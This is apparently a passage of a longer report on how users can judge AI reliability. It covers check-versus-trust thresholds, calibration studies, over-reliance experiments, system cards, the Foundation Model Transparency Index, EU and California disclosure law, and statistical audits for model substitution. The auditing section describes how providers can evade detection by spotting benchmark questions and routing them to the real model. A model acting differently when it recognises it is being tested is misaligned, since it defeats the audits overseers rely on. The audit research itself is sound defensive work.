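A cheap check makes even a mediocre model useful. It also raises the accuracy a model needs before the firm should act on its output unchecked, from 95% to 98.9%, because the firm now has a better alternative. A check that costs more than £9.50 is never the best choice.

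Real checks miss some errors. If the £2 check passes every right answer and one in ten wrong answers, the firm gains from using it only when the model is right more than 72% of the time. A model that is right 60% of the time would lose the firm £3.60 per answer.

### What to know about the system

Users usually start from a published test score to estimate $p$, but the score measures how one system answered one set of questions under particular conditions. They need to know how closely that system, those questions and those conditions match their own.

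| Information | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model and version | Applying one model's record to another with a similar name |
| Settings, tools and reasoning effort | Expecting the results of a test that used web search or long reasoning from a product that uses neither |
| Training cutoff and kinds of data | Taking old rules for current ones, or trusting the model on a subject it has seen little of |
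| Results on similar tasks, repeated and reworded | Taking one lucky run or one convenient wording for a general ability |
| How stated confidence has matched results | Reading "99% sure" as a 99% chance |
| Who ran the tests, and with what access | Taking a developer's selection of results for a fair sample |
| Notice of changes | Relying on the record of a model that the company has since replaced |

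Model names are easy to confuse, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant are 15 points apart on Epoch AI's index. Reasoning effort can matter as much, as the Google exam showed, and so can tools. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested five models on questions drawn from dermatology case reports, first alone and then with CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and earlier cases. With CORA, Gemma 3's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 60.2%, and GPT-5's from 77.1% to 80.5%. A clinic that read the higher figure for Gemma but used the model alone would expect three right answers in five and get fewer than two. The higher figure also covers only the 44% of questions for which CORA found enough evidence.

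The case reports came out after all five models' training cutoffs, so the models could not have learnt the answers in training. On older, public questions, CORA raised Gemma's accuracy by only 8.6 percentage points, perhaps because Gemma had already learnt more of that material. The older questions were also multiple-choice, which could explain some of the difference.

Small changes to a question can also make a model less accurate. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC news over 14 days in February 2026. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that many of the chatbots got over 90% of the multiple-choice questions right. But accuracy was lower in Hindi, and it fell sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong, which could easily happen when someone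 half-remembers a news story.

The number of test questions also matters. A model with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly will get 59 in a row right slightly less than 5% of the time. A user who wants to be reasonably sure that a model exceeds 95% therefore needs to see at least 59 correct answers in a row. Showing that it exceeds the 98.9% needed to skip a £2 check takes 284 correct answers in a row.

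A user needs a separate record of how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model says it is 99% sure of answers that are right 85% of the time. If the accounting firm believes it, the firm will act on those answers without checking them and lose an average of £20 on each. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) advises against presenting high stated confidence as a probability unless someone has validated it for the particular task and deployment.

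Developers know exactly which model they tested, but they can choose which results to publish. Outside testers have less reason to favor the product, though they may not know which version they tested. Any result can also go out of date. A study of delusional conversations tested one model twice, two months apart, and got opposite results.

### Asking the same questions every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) checks chatbots for outdated and inconsistent answers. The British fact-checking charity argues that AI companies should not be the only ones to assess their own products. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. The 22 ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff judged the answers on factuality, timeliness, consistency, civic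 responsibility and transparency, which includes admitting uncertainty and citing good sources.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods surrounding the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. In a handful of cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A person who asks only once can't see this inconsistency. The Open Data Institute also found high levels of inconsistency when it tested models on questions people ask about British public services.

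Consistency alone isn't enough, because a chatbot could keep giving last year's benefit rate after the rate has changed. The sample is also small, so a chatbot that got all 22 questions right could still be wrong on up to 13% of similar ones. Repeating the same questions doesn't narrow that range. Results on another task may be much worse. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions a trial earlier in the year in which leading models made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims.

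### What to know about a single answer

A system's track record gives the average chance that its answers are right. To judge one answer, the user also needs to know where its claims came from. If the answer matters, the user should save the question, the date, the model version, the settings and any documents the model retrieved, so that someone else can investigate a mistake later.

Checking an answer's sources can considerably change the estimate of how likely it is to be right. Chanda's team had three physicians judge whether CORA's citations supported each of 192 answers. When most of them found at least one supporting source, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. Both figures are below the accounting firm's 95% threshold.

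Sources also make checking faster. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking AI-generated answers against a document. People worked faster with the most relevant passages than with the full document, and did about as well. An AI-written explanation of whether the document supported the answer also helped them work quickly, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes.

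Some users look for this information without prompting. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), participants said they relied on an answer more when they could inspect its basis. Before believing the chatbot, one participant wanted to know whether it retrieved documents. Others repeated a question to see whether the answer changed. This check can expose an unstable answer but not an error that the model repeats every time.

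### How people judge answers without this information

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. The researchers showed 301 adults answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a third model, which the paper calls GPT-4o although its methods section names the smaller GPT-4o mini. Each person read the model's explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured the models' confidence by the probabilities the models gave to their answers or to "true", as described earlier.

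The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, little better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly due to the choice of questions, since the researchers included more doubtful answers than a normal sample would.

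In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. Participants' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

People's estimates improved when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, but their own answers did not. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user can check it or decline to act on it.

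These models are now old, but more recent experiments also find that people are poor at noticing unreliable advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five difficult two-option questions with an AI assistant. The assistant argued for the right answer always, half the time or never in the earlier conversations, depending on the group. When people learnt the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference.

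Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In another experiment, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. The researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong, so users may do better on subjects they know. But people often consult a model on subjects they don't know, and they may never learn whether its advice was right. They can't build a track record for the model from their own experience, so they need one from someone else.

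### Do warnings, confidence scores and citations help?

General warnings may only make people trust models less. In an experiment with 500 people seeking health information, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that explaining the risks reduced trust but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model.

People disagree about what confidence scores mean. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to verify it. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence scores and sources had small effects on how people judged an answer, and these effects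 disappeared once people learnt whether the answer was right.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, and each of the others saw it for either the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word.

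| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model (%) | Final answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4 | 65.7 |
| The whole answer | 65.7 | 61.7 |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9 | 64.6 |
| Each word | 73.0 | 64.8 |

None of the displays made people significantly more or less accurate. Marking each word made them agree with the model more often. Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step made them check less, and they clicked links on 32% of questions instead of 56%. The researchers did not select the uncertainty figures for quality, and such figures are often overconfident, so a score with a proven record might work better.

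In an experiment in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations also made people more confident without making them more accurate.

But citations can also mislead experts. In another part of their study, Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then decide whether to change their answers after seeing CORA's answer and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 8 of 23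 cases if they thought a citation supported CORA's, and in 23 of 25 cases otherwise.

The second comparison rests on only 48 decisions. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so physicians already persuaded by an answer may have judged its citations more favorably. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show how much the citations contributed to the improvement. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of cases, so the physicians would have scored higher on average by always following it, but they would have lost the cases they got right when CORA was wrong.

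### Choosing between two models

Suppose the accounting firm is choosing between two models. It tests both on 1,000 expenses that an accountant has already settled, all dated after the models' training cutoffs. It records the exact model versions and uses the same settings and tools it will use in practice. It also repeats and rewords some questions to see whether the answers change. Each model marks its answers as "sure" or "unsure". As before, the firm gains £10 from a right answer, loses £190 on a wrong one and pays £2 for a reliable check. The figures are invented.

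| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 940 | 900 |
| Answers marked "sure" | 1,000 | 800 |
| Wrong answers among those | 60 | 2 |
| Value if the firm checks nothing | −£2,000 | −£10,000 |
| Value if it checks everything | £7,400 | £7,000 |
| Value if it checks only "unsure" answers | −£2,000 | £8,220 |

Model A is more accurate, but it reports high confidence in every answer, so its confidence doesn't help the firm decide which answers to check. Model B makes more mistakes but marks nearly all of them as uncertain, so the firm can skip checking the 800 answers it doesn't mark. Two errors in those 800 suggest, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 0.9%, which is less than the 1.05% the firm can accept without checking. Model B is therefore the better choice, though a benchmark that reported only accuracy would favour Model A. If a check cost less than about £1, the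 firm would do better to use Model A and check everything.

Suppose the supplier updates Model B without telling the firm. The new version gets 930 answers right instead of 900, but marks all 1,000 as "sure". If the firm keeps checking only the "unsure" answers, it will check nothing and lose £4,000 on the next 1,000 expenses, even though the model has become more accurate. Checking a random 50 of the "sure" answers would cost £100 and have a 97% chance of finding at least one error.

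## Do developers disclose that information, and can it be confirmed?

Developers publish long documents about their leading models, but these contain little that would help a user estimate how often a model will be right on a particular task. Outsiders can sometimes confirm which model a service is running, mainly when anyone can download the model's weights.

### What a system card contains

A model card is a short description of a model, its intended uses and its test results. The leading companies now publish much longer documents, called system cards, that also cover safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long.

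Judging by its contents list, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about a page to the model's data and training, about a page to hallucinations, and nearly 30 pages to whether the model's written reasoning helps people monitor its behaviour. None of the headings before the section on dangerous capabilities mentions calibration or repeated runs, though the text beneath them might. The hallucinations section has one subsection, on cases that users flagged. Such cases can show whether a new model avoids its predecessor's known mistakes, but they can't give an error rate for ordinary questions, and they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

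Anthropic's cards are similarly brief about training data. The card for *Claude Fable 5* describes a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. An accountant couldn't learn from these descriptions how much tax law the model has seen. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outsider's summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one part of honesty and defines it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. This is looser than requiring that answers given with 80% confidence be correct 80% of the time.

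Companies are better at announcing changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log, and the company published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an October update to those two models.

A card can also show that one product name covers two levels of performance. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5, except where its safety classifiers intervene and its scores resemble those of the older Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes a passage from the card about a further restriction, which made Claude less effective at helping people build leading language models, and objects that users would not notice. The card also reports that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors did. Anthropic largely addressed this by updating the standing instructions that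 its own chat service gives the model, so a company that uses the model with different instructions may not benefit.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

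The final average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. These are some of the results that matter most to a user:

| Information | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Rules for naming and retiring versions | 7 at most |
| Amount of training data | 5 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
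| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |

Nearly every company publishes test scores, but few publish enough for anyone else to reproduce them. Outsiders also can't judge how much memorised answers inflated any company's scores.

A high score on the index doesn't mean a user has everything they need. None of the 100 indicators specifically covers calibration or results over repeated runs. A company can also earn a point without supplying the information. For example, a company that trained its model on another firm's computers and doesn't know how much energy they used can earn the point by saying so and naming the firm. Wan and colleagues also generally award the point when a company explains that a contract forbids disclosure.

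Companies scored lowest on disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, with an average of 15% of the points. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computing power.

### Has disclosure declined?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69. Much of the fall may come from changes to the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and companies that submit one tend to score higher. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also mentions the new criteria.

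Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Fewer companies than before described the stages of training. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, more than the average drop, so the new criteria probably don't explain all of it.

### Do more capable developers disclose more?

The index provides no evidence that developers of more capable models disclose more. The three highest scores went to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, none of which makes the most capable models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. xAI, which the researchers included because its model was among the most advanced, tied for last place. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing the resources used to build their models. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing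 power their final training run took, and companies were most secretive about the models that outside estimates suggest used the most computing power.

The leading companies do better on safety disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the four companies that published risk tests when they released their models, and among the three that published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

With only 13 companies, the effect of capability is hard to separate from that of the business model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points for upstream resources as the others. Business customers may insist on this information before they buy. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all published their models' weights but averaged only 30 points, so publishing weights doesn't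 guarantee that a company is open about other aspects of its models.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data and that competition discourages them from revealing their computing power. Disclosure is still possible under these pressures, since IBM earned all 34 points in this area. But IBM's model isn't among the leaders, so IBM has less to lose if disclosure helps competitors copy it.

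The index assessed flagship models as of May 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so it doesn't cover what companies disclose about late-2026 models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of leading models still rarely reported results on responsible AI benchmarks.

### What the law requires, and who sees it

The European Union's AI Act requires several documents, but most of them go to regulators or other companies. The strongest duty to inform users concerns high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Articles 13 and 15 require the provider to tell the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, how accurate the system is, how the provider measured that accuracy, and what known circumstances could reduce it. The articles don't mention calibration.

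The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never receive the accuracy statement the rules require, provided the tool's design did not change significantly.

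Since August 2025, Article 53 has required three kinds of document for general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots. Models released before then have until August 2027. California has two relevant laws, both in effect since January 2026. The table shows who receives each document.

| Document | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and limitations of a high-risk system | Organisations that use it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
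| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model | EU and national authorities, on request | 2 August 2025 |
| The model's abilities and limitations | Companies that build it into their own AI systems | 2 August 2025 |
| Summary of the content used for training | The public | 2 August 2025 |
| California's transparency report on a frontier model | The public | 1 January 2026 |
| California's summary of training datasets | The public | 1 January 2026 |

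The accounting firm described earlier would get little information under these laws. Sorting a client's expenses is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so the firm has no right to an accuracy statement. It also isn't entitled to the document on abilities and limitations unless it builds its own AI system on the model. It could read the public summaries of training data, but these describe the sources only in general terms and don't show how well the model learnt from them. Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open licence don't have to produce the second and third documents, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

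The transparency report required by California law covers a model's intended uses and restrictions, and the largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks. The report doesn't have to state how accurate the model is. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most developers don't publish how many they used, so outsiders often can't tell which models the law covers.

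Regulators can see more than the public can. ComplexDiscovery reported in mid-2026 that the EU's AI Office would still gain its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, despite the postponement. The office can now demand a developer's technical documentation and fine a company that doesn't comply. It may catch false statements this way, but users don't get access to the documents as a result.

### Is this the model it claims to be?

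Published results for a model are useful to customers only if the service they use runs that model. Many companies sell access to models they didn't make, and customers see only the text that comes back. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that advertises the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 but runs the 8-billion-parameter one. A provider could also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. If the substitute costs a tenth as much to run, using it for 10% of requests saves 9% of the computing bill, and no single answer would reveal the substitution.

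If the model's weights are public, an auditor can run a trusted copy and compare its responses with the service's. Since responses vary at random, the auditor has to compare many of them. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two responses from the trusted copy, $y$ and $y'$ are two from the service, and $k$ measures how similar two responses are. If both sources run the same model in the same way, responses from different sources are as similar as responses from the same source, and the result is zero.

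Suppose an auditor asks for the name of an animal, and $k$ is 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise. The trusted copy returns "dog" 80% of the time and "cat" 20%, while the service returns "dog" 60% of the time and "cat" 40%. Two replies match 68% of the time if both come from the trusted copy, 52% if both come from the service and 56% if one comes from each, so the squared discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. The auditor then has to check that a gap this large is unlikely to arise by chance. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes earlier work that used such a test to flag public services whose outputs differed from those of the published weights.

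The same paper proposes a test based on ranks. For each of, say, 200 prompts, the auditor generates 99 responses from the trusted copy, adds the service's response, and ranks all 100 by a score such as how probable the model finds the text. If the service runs the same model in the same way, its response is equally likely to land in any position, so about 20 of the 200 should fall in the bottom tenth. If 40 did, an honest explanation would seem unlikely, because chance alone would produce that result less than once in 10,000 tests. The researchers tried their test on services that had replaced the model, trained it further or compressed it by storing its weights less precisely (quantization). They also compared their test with older ones on three public services.

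### What makes substitution hard to detect

Partial substitution is much harder to detect than a complete swap. Suppose the advertised model gets 90% of a set of questions right and the substitute gets 80%. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about 70 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a complete swap. If the provider uses the substitute for only 10% of requests, accuracy falls from 90% to 89%, and the auditor needs about 5,700 questions. Comparing the text of the answers reveals more than counting the correct ones, but partial substitution is still harder to detect.

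If 50 of 1,000 services cheat, a test with those error rates will catch 40 of them but also wrongly flag about 48 honest services. A second test would clear nearly all of those honest services if the false alarms happened by chance, but not if they resulted from how the services run the model.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this second cause. An honest provider may use a different temperature, add its own instructions to each prompt or discourage repeated words, and any of these can make the service's text look unusual for the model. But these changes tend to shift all the responses together, while a substitute produces individual responses that remain unusual at any temperature. The method first adjusts for the common shift, then tests what is left. According to the paper, other tests that were required to allow for the same legitimate settings had no power to detect substitution in 10% of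 200 requests.

The paper on the rank-based test notes that providers can also avoid detection by quantizing the model, switching models at random, or recognising benchmark questions and sending them to the real model. Auditors therefore do better with prompts that look like ordinary customers' requests.

These tests need a trusted copy of the model, which can be expensive to run. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes of memory. A customer without the hardware can send the same prompts to several companies that host the model. If one host's answers differ from all the others', that host is worth investigating, though agreement among hosts doesn't prove that any of them runs the original.

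Outsiders can't run their own copy of a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, but they can compare a reseller's service with the developer's own, or save a service's answers to a set of prompts and repeat the prompts later. The second method can show that a service has changed, but not whether it ran the advertised model at first.

### Proof from hardware or mathematics

Attestation would let a service prove what it is running, so customers wouldn't have to infer it from the text it returns. The secure enclaves in Google's double-blind pilot produce a signed fingerprint of the software inside them. If the fingerprint also covers the model's weights, a developer could publish the fingerprint of the version its auditors tested. Customers could then check that the same version answered them, and the developer would not have to reveal the weights.

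The check applies only to what the fingerprint includes. If a program outside the enclave decides which model receives each request, that program could still send some requests to a cheaper model, so each answer needs its own proof. As in the pilot, the customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever verifies the signature.

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a mathematical commitment to its weights, which keeps them secret but prevents the provider from changing them unnoticed. With each answer, the provider supplies a proof that the committed weights produced that text. However, for large models, generating the proof takes far more computation than generating the answer.

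### Signed records for images and video

Users also need to know where pictures, recordings and videos came from. C2PA, developed by a coalition of technology and media companies, is a standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The record can state which camera or AI system made the file and what edits followed. It also includes a fingerprint of the content, and the signer uses a private key to sign the whole record. Anyone can then check the signature and recompute the fingerprint, which won't match if someone has altered the content without updating the record.

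A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since. It doesn't show that the event in the picture happened as it appears to have. A photographer can stage a scene, or point a signing camera at a screen that displays an AI-generated image. The signed record that the camera took the photograph would still be accurate. A genuine photograph can also be published with a false caption.

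A missing signed record proves little, because many genuine files never had one and a screenshot usually removes it. EU law now requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect, and signed records are one way to do this. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for older ones. People who want to deceive can still use tools that don't mark their output, so a viewer can't assume an unmarked picture is real.
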